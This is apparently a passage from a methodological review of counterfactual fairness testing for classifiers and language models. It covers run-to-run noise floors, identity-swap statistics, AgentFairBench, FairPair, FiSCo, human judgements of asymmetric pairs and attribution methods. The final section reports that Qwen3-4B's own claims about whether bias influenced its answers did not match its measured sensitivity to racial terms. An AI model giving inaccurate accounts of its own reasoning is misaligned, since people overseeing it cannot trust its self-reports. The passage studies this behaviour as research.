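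Suppose a model ignores identity terms, but its score for any given text varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variation follows a bell curve, two runs differ by $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$ standard deviations on average, so an evaluator would find an average swap gap of about 0.056 even though the model has no bias. This gap is the noise floor, the average change between runs when nothing has been swapped.

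A trained BERT classifier returns the same score each time it receives the same text, so its noise floor is zero. A chatbot-style model usually picks each token at random according to the token probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, but its answers can still vary when it runs on a hosted service. The service processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts at temperature 0 to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model hosted by Groq. The model's decisions differed in 22 of 960 comparisons between runs.

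### Why small effects barely change the flip rate

Suppose a model flags a comment with probability $p$ and its swapped version with probability $q$. If the evaluator runs each version once, the decisions differ when the model flags only one of them, so the expected flip rate is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two runs on the original differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs on the swapped version differ with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average of these two is the noise floor for the pair, $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves

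$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The expected flip rate exceeds the noise floor by only the square of the identity effect. If the swap raises the probability of a flag from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected flip rate is 50% and the noise floor is 49%. Few tests are large enough to detect that one-point difference, so a flip rate close to the noise floor is not evidence that identity terms have no effect on a model's predictions.

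Bellibatlu and colleagues derive this result and warn about measuring the floor on the original texts alone. If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.9, the expected flip rate is 26%, but two runs on the original differ 32% of the time. The flip rate is below the apparent floor even though the swap has an effect.

With more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared changes in their probabilities. This helps explain DeepSeek's results in the emergency triage test. Its flip rate was about the same with and without the patient's identity, even though the gender swap put women at a net disadvantage.

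Because of the square, a large effect can also produce only a small excess. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 had a flip rate of 10.88% and a baseline of 9.00%. If the decisions were binary and the baseline applied to both versions, the 1.88-point difference would correspond to a typical shift of about 14 percentage points in the probability of a decision.

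Testing the direction of the flips is more sensitive. If identity has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. Among 20 flips, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then happen only about 4% of the time. The exact McNemar test calculates this probability and needs only one run per version.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated tests in which a swap shifted the probability of a decision by 0.10. In one scenario the shift always went in the same direction, and in the other it went up in half the cases and down in the rest. The table shows how often the McNemar test detected an effect.

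| Cases | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 5.2% |

The flip rate was about 12% in both scenarios, and the shift accounted for less than one percentage point of that. With 300 cases, the test nearly always detected the consistent effect but almost never the mixed one. An evaluator has to run each version several times and estimate $(p-q)^2$ directly to detect effects that cancel out.

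### How much clinical models vary between runs

Bellibatlu and colleagues' main experiment measured noise in a simulated medical assistant. For each of 16 invented patients, a language model judged how urgent the case was, ordered tests, reconsidered the case after seeing the results, chose medication and wrote up the visit. The researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. They ran each description repeatedly, ten times for most models, without changing anything.

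| Model | Noise floor | 95% confidence interval | Noise floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0.4–5.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | 3.7–9.6% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.6–11.7% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 6.8–12.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 18.1–24.8% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 19.4–28.4% | 2.7% |

A model's size did not predict its noise floor. Of the models whose size is known, the two smallest are Qwen3 4B, which had the lowest floor, and Phi-3 Mini, which had the highest. The researchers ran Qwen3, Mistral, Llama and Phi-3 on their own computer, where they could set the temperature. They could not set it in the software they used to reach the two Claude models.

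The noise floor also depends on the decision. Haiku's repeated runs disagreed in 2.2% of comparisons about intensive care and 17.9% of those about whether to be cautious with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, so part of that variation may come from the vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, so the noise came from the other 21.

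Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of Haiku's noise (interval 18% to 64%). Voting helps little when a model's answers are close to evenly split. It also changes the system under test, so a hospital that uses single answers would be testing a five-vote system instead of the one it uses.

A small pilot shows how easily noise can look like bias. The researchers compared a reference description of four patients with versions that changed details such as race, sex and insurance, and ran each once. Changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, altered 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the reference description unchanged altered 5. The researchers later found that they had accidentally reworded one of the reference prompts, and they do not claim that the pilot found a disparity.

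### Matching the noise floor to the number of groups

Some of the same researchers found a different problem when they compared more than two groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether names affect a model's decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients. They wrote 48 profiles with no demographic details, then made six versions of each by adding names that suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model gave each version a yes-or-no decision and a score, which for job applicants ran from 0 to 100. The main measure was the range of each profile's six scores (the highest minus the lowest), averaged over all profiles.

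An earlier draft of the paper divided this range of six scores by the difference between two runs on the same input. The researchers took the result, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial disparity. Almost all of that ratio arose because six scores tend to have a larger range than two, even when every difference is random.

Morla and colleagues prove this for any distribution of noise. If $F(x)$ is the probability that a score is at most $x$, the expected range of $k$ independent scores is

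$$E[R_k] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[1 - F(x)^k - (1-F(x))^k\right] dx$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that $x$ lies between the lowest and highest scores. $x$ falls outside that range only if all $k$ scores are on the same side of it. For normally distributed noise, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two, so the range for six is 2.25 times as wide.

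Other measures depend differently on the number of groups. The table gives each measure's expected value when identity has no effect, in standard deviations of normally distributed noise. The ranges come from Morla and colleagues, and the other two columns follow from the formulas for IU and the swap gap.

| Groups | IU | Swap gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
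| 6 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 2.53 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 3.08 |

The swap gap's noise floor stays the same because the measure averages two-way differences, but the floor for IU falls because averaging the swapped versions removes some of their noise. An evaluator who compared a six-group IU with the difference between two runs would therefore set the floor too high and could miss a real effect.

The share of texts with mixed verdicts, like the range, grows with the number of groups. If a model randomly flags a comment 10% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time.

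The remedy is to calculate the noise floor with the same formula and the same number of groups as the bias score. Morla and colleagues used repeated runs to estimate how much each profile's scores vary, simulated sets of six scores that differed only by that noise, and divided the observed range by the simulated range. A ratio above 1 means the six versions differ more than expected from noise alone.

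### Why AgentFairBench's two tests disagreed

The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the prompt, for example by asking for a direct decision, step-by-step reasoning, or a simulated debate between two reviewers. Their main analysis covers 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt.

Only 23 combinations had a usable ratio. In the other 11, all from Llama, repeated runs were so similar that the noise floor was zero or close to it, and dividing by it gave no meaningful result. The median of the 23 ratios was 0.88. Two combinations, both from Llama, had confidence intervals entirely above 1.

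Eleven combinations had intervals entirely below 1, meaning that the six versions differed less than expected from noise alone. This is possibly because the researchers collected some repeated runs in June and others in August through different software. Any change in the service between those dates would increase the differences between runs but not those among the six versions within a run, making the noise floor too high.

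The second test checks whether some groups consistently score higher than others. The researchers averaged each group's scores over all profiles and took the difference between the highest and lowest averages. They shuffled the group labels at random within each profile, recalculated the difference, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the names have no effect, the difference with the real labels should be typical of the differences with shuffled labels. The test can't use the average range from the first analysis, because shuffling the labels within a profile doesn't change that profile's highest and lowest scores.

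After correction for the number of tests, four combinations, all concerning hiring, showed a consistent order. None of the four had a range clearly above its noise floor, and neither of the two Llama combinations with unusually wide ranges showed a consistent order.

The tests disagree because they measure different things. When Sonnet decided directly on job applicants, the average range was 5.62 points and the ratio was 0.97, which implies a noise standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Lowering one group's score by 2 points would widen that range only slightly. But averaging over 24 profiles reduces the standard error of each group's mean to about 0.5 points, so the second test would clearly detect the same shift.

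A wide range without a consistent order could arise if a name raised some applicants' scores and lowered others'. Morla and colleagues call the two Llama results scatter rather than disparity. This is reasonable for differences between groups, but individual unfairness does not require a consistent order. An applicant whose score depends on a name is treated unfairly even if the effect cancels out across applicants. However, the two results are also weak evidence of individual unfairness, because Llama's noise floors were unstable.

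In all four combinations with a consistent order, names that suggest white men had the lowest average score. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The direction is less certain than these results suggest, because the test does not identify which group differs, and Black men's names had the lowest average in a combination that narrowly missed significance, with a larger gap of 4.5 points.

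The names also differ in more than race and gender. Ten volunteers who saw them without any profile identified the intended race every time. They also associated the Black names with lower social class in 56% of ratings, compared with 0% for the white names, and the Hispanic names with being foreign-born in 95%. Any effect is therefore a response to all these associations together. With only five names per group, an effect of particular names could also be mistaken for a group effect.

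The hiring test would detect a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group 98% of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only 66% of the time. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each, which would detect the smaller shift 97% of the time.

### Changes caused by any rewording

Repeated runs on the same text can't show how much a model's answers change simply because the text was edited. Swapping one name for another from the same group can measure this. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses a paraphrase as the baseline instead, since any text can be reworded. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%.

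As a control, they recommend paraphrases that change about as many tokens as the swap. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests on an earlier medical dataset showed a significant effect of gender or writing style, about as many as expected by chance at the 5% level. The method did detect a clear gender bias in classifying occupations from biographies, so it can pick up real effects.

But two similar flip rates are weak evidence that gender has no effect, for the same reason that a flip rate near the noise floor is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues found that probability-based measures were far more sensitive than flip rates, and they used a signed regression to estimate the direction and size of an effect.

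### Measuring differences in generated text

When a model writes a paragraph, there is no single score or decision to compare, so Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) compared many paragraphs in *FairPair*. They asked models to continue sentences such as "John is a man, working as a doctor" and the same sentence about Jane. They then rewrote the continuations about John to refer to Jane, and compared these with those the models had originally written about her.

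A scoring tool can itself be biased. In one example, a toxicity classifier gave a sentence a 14% higher score when "black man" replaced "white man". Rewriting both texts to be about Jane prevents a difference in the name from affecting the scores.

The researchers sampled 100 continuations for each prompt. Let $B$ be the average difference between texts from the two sets, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the average differences within each set. The FairPair score is

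$$\frac{B^2}{V_1 V_2}$$

A score of 1 means that texts from the two prompts differ no more than texts from the same prompt. On sentiment, five of the six models scored between 1.00 and 1.03, and InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 1.09. InstructGPT's absolute difference between the two sets of texts was smaller than that of most other models, but its texts also varied less, so the difference was larger relative to that variation.

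A score just above 1 can still reflect a real effect, because a small shift barely changes the average absolute difference when the texts already vary a lot. Unequal variation raises the score even when the average sentiment is the same, so a high score does not mean that a model wrote more negatively about one person. InstructGPT's sentiment, for example, varied more for Jane than for John.

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiSCo, a method that compares the content of longer answers. A language model splits each answer into claims and checks whether another answer supports them. The similarity of two answers is the share of their claims that the other answer supports. A statistical test then compares the similarity of answers between groups with their similarity within groups.

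Xu and colleagues tested the method on sets of answers generated from the same persona or from different ones. FiSCo's verdicts were right 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative and 50% for FairPair. However, the personas could differ in much more than identity. One example paired a recent graduate with a middle-aged worker who had over ten years of experience. The result therefore shows that FiSCo can detect differences in content, but it is weaker evidence that FiSCo can detect subtle bias.

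Across nine models, FiSCo found significant differences on between 5% and 37% of prompts. These figures probably overstate how often the models treated groups differently. A test at the 5% level flags about 5% of prompts even when there is no difference. The test also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but the 190 pairs come from only 20 answers, ten per group. One unusual answer affects 19 of those pairs, so the test can overstate the significance of a difference. Calculating significance by shuffling the group labels among the 20 answers would avoid this problem.

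### Estimating an effect and its uncertainty

An evaluator should run the original and every altered version of each text several times, using the deployed system's settings. Running the versions in random order prevents a change in the service from affecting only one of them. Some systems accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and using the same seed for every version can cancel part of the noise.

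For each text, let $d_r$ be the score of the swapped version minus that of the original in run $r$. With $R$ runs, the mean difference $\bar d$ estimates the signed effect. Squaring $\bar d$ overstates the squared effect because some noise remains in the mean, so the evaluator subtracts that part:

$$\bar d^{\,2} - \frac{s_d^2}{R}$$

where $s_d^2$ is the sample variance of the differences between runs. If five runs give differences of 0.04, −0.02, 0.06, 0.00 and 0.02, the mean is 0.02 and the variance is 0.001. The corrected squared effect is $0.0004 - 0.0002 = 0.0002$. The same formula works for decisions if a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0.

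Averaging the signed effects over all texts shows whether the model favours one group. Averaging the corrected squares and taking the square root gives the typical size of the effect, including effects that cancel out in the signed average. Some corrected squares will be negative by chance, but they should stay in the average because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

Confidence intervals should treat the source text as the unit. In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws a new random sample of source texts, allowing repeats, and keeps all versions and runs of each text together. The evaluator then recalculates the effect and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

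The choice of unit greatly affects the width of the interval. Haiku's noise floor of 8.7% came from 4,320 comparisons, but these involve only 16 patients. Treating the comparisons as independent would give an interval of about 7.8% to 9.5%. Resampling by patient gave 5.6% to 11.7%, which is more than three times as wide.

A result with no significant effect should come with the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected. For $n$ texts, one run per version and a flip rate of $f$, the smallest average shift that a test of direction would detect 80% of the time is roughly

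$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

With a flip rate of 12%, this is about 10 percentage points for 100 texts and 3 for 1,000. More runs per text reduce the noise, but only more texts reduce the uncertainty from differences between texts.

An evaluator can also state which effects the results rule out. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that race and sex changed pain ratings by less than one point on a ten-point scale. Their first experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so they report only that they detected no difference in those decisions.

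## Human and model judgements of swapped pairs

Repeated runs can show that a swap really changed a model's prediction, but not that the change was unfair, because some swaps also change what the sentence means. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently. An evaluator who includes this pair will wrongly count the difference as individual unfairness.

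Garg and colleagues point out that requiring equal scores for an asymmetric pair like this one can harm the group the insult targets, because a classifier can meet the requirement by letting both sentences through.

### Abuse that depends on the identity term

The error analysis by Garg and colleagues shows some of this harm. After strong logit pairing, their network missed 83 toxic comments that it had previously caught, and 27 of these came from asymmetric pairs, compared with none of the 20 that it newly caught. If asymmetry did not affect which comments the network lost, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 1,000 times. The training therefore seems to have made the network worse at recognizing abuse that depends on the group it names, although the researchers do not say whether the person who labeled the comments knew which network had made each error.

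They work around this by measuring the swap gap separately on harmless comments and focusing on that figure. Suppose that "gay" is the only one of 50 identity terms that turns "That's so ..." into an insult. If the original comment names any other group, 48 of its 49 swapped versions are also harmless, so only 2% of the pairs are asymmetric. If the original is "That's so gay", all 49 pairs are asymmetric. Starting from harmless comments therefore avoids most asymmetric pairs without anyone having to inspect them.

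Restricting the test to harmless comments requires human labels, which the swap gap itself does not need. The restricted test also misses unequal protection from abuse. If a classifier catches "I hate Muslims" but misses "I hate Christians", the test excludes the error because both comments are toxic. Some harmless comments still form asymmetric pairs, such as those about "black power", which a swap can turn into "white power". The method suits toxicity better than sentiment, because neither a positive nor a negative label identifies the comments whose meaning depends on the group.

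Restricting logit pairing to harmless comments does not protect the asymmetric pairs either. Garg and colleagues trained one network this way, and its swap gap on toxic comments was still just 0.029, compared with 0.241 for the ordinary network. As with pairing on all comments, the network had learned to represent the identity terms almost as synonyms, so it treated them nearly alike in insults too.

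### Filtering swaps with a language model

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to remove asymmetric pairs automatically. Their example is a hateful post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves the post hateful, but replacing it with "women" makes it nonsensical. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate the probability of each version, multiplying the probability of every word given the words before it:

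$$P(x) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The filter kept a swapped version $x'$ only if GPT-2 gave it at least the probability of the original, $P(x') \ge P(x)$. The method deliberately relies on GPT-2's stereotypes. For example, a sentence about terrorism should become less probable when another group replaces Muslims, so the filter would discard that swap.

The researchers applied this to about two million posts from the social network Gab, each of which mentioned one group. In 2.9% of them, the original term gave the most probable version. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, adds that the original term ranked in the top tenth in 13.9% of posts. With 64 alternatives for each post, random ranking would give about 1.5% and 10%. For most posts, then, the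 ranking contains little information about which group the writer had in mind.

Word frequency may be part of the reason. GPT-2 gives common words higher probabilities, so replacing a rare group name with a common one will often pass the filter even if it changes the meaning. The rule also depends on which text came first, which should not affect whether the two deserve equal treatment. If "That's so gay" is more probable than "That's so straight", the filter discards the pair when the insult is the original but keeps it when "That's so straight" is the original.

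Human checks moderately supported the filter. For 500 posts in which the original term ranked first, three annotators guessed the missing term from four options and were right 74.88% of the time. This suggests that the surrounding words in those posts pointed to one group. For 250 other posts, the annotators chose which of two swaps better preserved the sentence, and agreed with GPT-2 63.07% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The annotators were authors of the paper and knew what the method was for.

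The researchers then used logit pairing to train BERT classifiers on hate speech from Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table compares ways of choosing the pairs. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. The gaps are differences in logits, measured on simple templates and on sentences that express stereotypes.

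| Training | Gab, F1 | Gab, template gap | Gab, stereotype gap | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, template gap | Stormfront, stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3 | 1.99 | 2.22 | 78.5 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Swaps in non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 77.6 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Random words as swaps | 66.5 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 80.6 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Swaps that pass the filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 82.0 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

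Filtering preserved accuracy better than Garg and colleagues' rule of using only non-hateful posts, and it reduced the template gap much more. On Stormfront, however, most of the gain in F1 also appeared when the swaps were random words, so filtering cannot explain all of it. On harmless newspaper sentences, the spread in false positive rates between groups fell from 6.6 to 2.4 points for the Gab classifier and from 11.5 to 2.0 for the Stormfront one. But the spread in true positive rates changed little on Gab (38.3 to 37.5) and rose on Stormfront (40.8 to 42.8).

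The stereotype gap is the more revealing result. The filter is meant to let a classifier treat asymmetric pairs differently, so in the 2020 version Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues expected a higher gap on stereotypes. The gap instead fell from 0.50 to 0.04, and they acknowledged that it had not risen. In the later version they treat a lower gap on the same kind of sentence as an improvement. The experiments therefore don't show that a filtered classifier still responds to identity terms where the meaning depends on them. The experiments may be unable to show this because, as the researchers note, a stereotype is not always hateful, and two harmless sentences should get the same label.

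### Asking people which pairs should match

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers in the United States two versions of an online comment and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one but not the other. Nine workers judged each of 720 pairs. The comments in a pair differed in whether they mentioned men or women, Christians or Muslims, or black or white people. A third of the pairs came from word swaps, a third from GPT-3, and a third from a neural network trained to rewrite mentions of groups.

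For the word swaps, workers said in 85.9% of their answers that different treatment would be unfair, and a majority said so for 97.5% of the 240 pairs. The second figure is higher partly because it counts majority votes. If every worker had an independent 86% chance of giving that answer on every pair, the majority would give it for more than 99% of pairs, and about one pair would fail the vote by chance. Six failed, so a few pairs were probably asymmetric. Some failures came from the replacement itself, as when "white house" became "black house" or a comment called Barack Obama white.

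Asymmetric pairs were much more common in a second sample. Dorner and colleagues drew 500 pairs at random from a larger pool and asked five workers per pair what the average American would think. The majority called for equal treatment in 78.8% of the pairs. The pool is a better explanation for the drop than the change of question, which is unlikely to matter because workers in the first study gave almost the same answers for themselves and for the average American. The pool used longer word lists and allowed swaps between categories, so "You boys don't go fishing" could become "You Hindus don't go fishing". Workers often accepted different treatment for such pairs, because addressing people by their religion can sound mocking. An evaluator who swaps only within gender, race or religion should therefore have fewer asymmetric pairs than one who swaps any term for any other.

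These judgements also help estimate how much asymmetric pairs inflate the flip rate. An ordinary classifier changed its decision on 21.5% of the pairs in the larger pool, but on 17.9% of those in the sample that people thought deserved equal treatment. These figures imply a rate of roughly 35% on the pairs that people would treat differently, though this estimate is uncertain because the two measured rates have margins of error of 1.5 and 2.1 points. Most of the flips remain without the asymmetric pairs, so asymmetry does not explain the classifier's sensitivity to identity terms.

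Workers could also say that the moderator might delete one comment and keep the other, but not the reverse. Individual unfairness ignores direction, so it cannot distinguish a classifier that scores "That's so gay" above "That's so straight" from one that reverses the order. An evaluator with these judgements could count only differences in the wrong direction.

Human labels are expensive, so Dorner and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 5,490 labeled pairs to recognize the asymmetric ones. At the standard threshold, it found 28.6% of them. Its accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 78.8% for calling every pair symmetric. Using it to filter the training pairs for a toxicity classifier brought no clear benefit. The toxicity classifier treated 97.4% of the human-approved pairs alike when trained with the filter and 96.5% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

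Disagreement among the workers limited what the filter could learn. The researchers collected two more answers for each of 500 pairs that one worker had marked for equal treatment and on which the filter was least certain. For 47% of these pairs, the new majority answer differed from the first worker's. A majority vote hides this disagreement, and Dorner and colleagues suggest that some applications might require equal treatment whenever even one person believes it necessary. They caution that their workers were neither experts in discrimination law nor the people most affected by moderation.

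### Can anyone change only the identity?

Comparing swapped pairs assumes that identity can vary while everything else stays fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects this assumption for race. Much of law and social science defines racial discrimination as the difference race makes to the treatment of otherwise identical people. The usual objection is that nobody can change a person's race, which experimenters can answer by sending employers identical résumés under different names.

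Kohler-Hausmann objects that race is not a detachable trait such as a name or a skin colour. On the constructivist view, slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation produced racial categories, and these categories shape how people interpret everything else about a person. Two people who differ only in race therefore do not really match, because their shared traits carry different meanings. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, and that a causal effect alone cannot justify the condemnation. Justifying it requires an account of what the racial categories mean in society and a moral theory of fair treatment.

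Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about other things. This complicates a common defence of such experiments, that they vary only the decision-maker's perception of race. If a prosecutor who reads that a defendant is Black also forms beliefs about income or a criminal record, the researcher must decide whether those beliefs are part of the effect of race or should be held constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend the view of fair treatment behind that decision, but they do not reject experiments on discrimination.

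Name swaps raise the same difficulty. The volunteers who rated names for Morla and colleagues' hiring test often associated the Black names with a lower social class. One evaluator might treat class as a separate influence and replace those names with ones that suggest the same class as the white names. Another could reasonably keep them, arguing that real employers respond to the whole impression a name makes. The formula for individual unfairness does not determine which choice is right.

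Garg and colleagues cite Kohler-Hausmann's article and answer that they edit texts, not people. This is a good answer for a classifier, because both texts exist and anyone can run the classifier on them and compare the results without imagining a person who has lived as a member of another race.

But this answer limits the measure to a claim about words. An evaluator can say that replacing "straight" with "gay" raises a score by 0.96, but needs a further argument to say that the classifier discriminates against gay people. The answer also leaves part of the objection unanswered, because even a precise edit can change the meaning of the words around it. Readers understand "That's so" differently when the next word changes from "straight" to "gay". By excluding asymmetric pairs, Garg and colleagues accept that someone must judge which differences are wrong before the score can count as a measure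 of unfairness. That judgement is easy for "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", but much harder for a phrase like "black power", whose meaning depends on a group's history.

### Do people see the same predictions as biased?

If individual unfairness captures what people mean by bias, predictions with high scores should look biased to them. Krishna, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) tested this for gender in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*. They trained one classifier to predict occupations from biographies and another to detect toxic comments, then took 900 texts that each classifier had misclassified. At least three crowdworkers judged whether the prediction for each text seemed biased. For about half of the texts, the majority said it did. Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.43 for biographies and 0.47 for comments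 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers compared these ratings with a swap measure and with their own measure, accumulated prediction sensitivity. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and calculus gives the rate at which each class probability $f_k$ would change if one of those numbers $x_i$ changed slightly. The measure is a weighted average of the sizes of these rates:

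$$P = \sum_{k}\sum_{i} w_k \left|\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right| v_i$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of each class, which they kept the same for every class, and $v_i$ is the weight of each input. They tried several ways of giving more weight to words that signal gender. One used a fixed list. Another used a second classifier trained to predict gender from the text, which also gives weight to words that only correlate with gender in the data, as "volleyball" might. Some versions multiplied the weights by embeddings, the numbers that represent the words.

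| Measure | Correlation with ratings, biographies | Correlation with ratings, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all words equal | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Gender swap | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Sensitivity, listed words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Sensitivity, listed words and embeddings | 0.363 | 0.295 |
| Sensitivity, gender classifier | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| Sensitivity, gender classifier and embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

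The best version agreed with the raters significantly better than the swap measure did. The results in the table suggest that this improvement came more from the vocabulary than from sensitivity, which Krishna and colleagues credit. With listed words only, sensitivity beat the swap measure by only 0.014 and 0.013. Most of the remaining improvement came from including words not on the list. A swap measure with a broader vocabulary might have gained as much, although replacing "volleyball" with a male equivalent would be harder than weighting it.

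Neither measure agreed closely with the raters. A correlation of 0.326 accounts for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.441 for about 19%. However, the raters saw a single text and judged whether the error fitted a stereotype, whereas a swap measures whether the prediction changes with the identity terms. One example in the raters' instructions was a woman with 25 years of experience in data analytics whom the classifier had labeled a nurse. That looks biased, but the classifier might give the same label to a man, in which case the pronoun did not cause the error. A swap may also change a score a great deal without producing an error that anyone would recognize as a stereotype.

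Krishna and colleagues also sampled only misclassified texts, in order to find more biased predictions. The correlations may therefore not hold in ordinary use, where most predictions are correct.

### Tracing a prediction to the identity term

Token attribution methods estimate how much each word in a text contributed to a prediction. Occlusion, one of the simplest, hides a word and records how much the probability changes. Other methods use the same kind of rates that Krishna and colleagues used, or the weight that the model's attention mechanism gives each word. Wang and colleagues applied 16 variants to hate speech classifiers. For each comment, they took the largest absolute attribution to any identity term and tested whether it correlated with the comment's IU.

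| Method | Correlation with IU, BERT | Correlation with IU, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In these results for race, the best correlation with IU was 0.66 for BERT but only 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, or about 44% and 10% of the variation in IU. The correlation depends heavily on the choice of method. The two gradient rows use the same rates, but taking the mean lets positive and negative values cancel, which removes almost all of the correlation.

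Occlusion and IU both involve changing the identity term and rerunning the model, but occlusion removes the term while a swap replaces it. Suppose a classifier gives a comment a score of 0.60 when it names either Muslims or Christians, but 0.20 when the name is hidden. The attribution is 0.40 and the IU is zero, because the score depends heavily on whether a religious term is present but not on which religion it names.

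This distinction may explain why the most accurate explanations were not the best at finding unfairness. To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues masked the words each method identified as important and observed the effect on the prediction. DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the network's layers, did best on BERT in this test, but its correlation with IU was only 0.40. Gradient size did much worse in the test but had a correlation of 0.50.

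Attribution is useful when an evaluator has no suitable replacement for a term, but it still requires a list of terms to look for. Swapping is usually simpler when it is possible, because running Qwen3-4B on one altered comment gives the two-group score directly, while occlusion needs a separate run for each hidden word.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people find biased predictions. They chose 48 comments related to race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. Annotators judged the toxicity of each comment themselves, then saw three explanations of the model's prediction. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias.

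The bias ratings correlated with IU at 0.43 when the explanation came from occlusion with absolute values, 0.40 with attention and 0.34 with ordinary occlusion. The correlation was 0.12 with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, even though annotators found those explanations the easiest to interpret. An explanation can therefore be easy to interpret without helping people find the predictions that a swap would change.

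With 48 comments, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.64 if each comment counts as one observation, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The study also had no group that rated bias without an explanation, so the annotators might have done as well by reading only the comment and the prediction. The study used IU as the standard of success, whereas Krishna and colleagues tested a swap measure against human ratings. When human ratings and a swap measure disagree, neither study can show which is wrong.

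### Asking a model whether it was biased

It is cheaper to have a language model do the checking. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B classify 4,000 comments related to race and asked it after each answer whether stereotypes or racial bias had influenced it. The model answered yes for 86 comments, whose average IU was 0.065 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for the other 3,914. The predictions it flagged therefore barely depended on the racial term.

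The model had labeled all 86 comments toxic. One possible explanation is that it judged whether the comment was racist instead of what was asked. A blatantly racist comment can have a toxicity probability close to 1 whichever group it names, which would make its IU very low.

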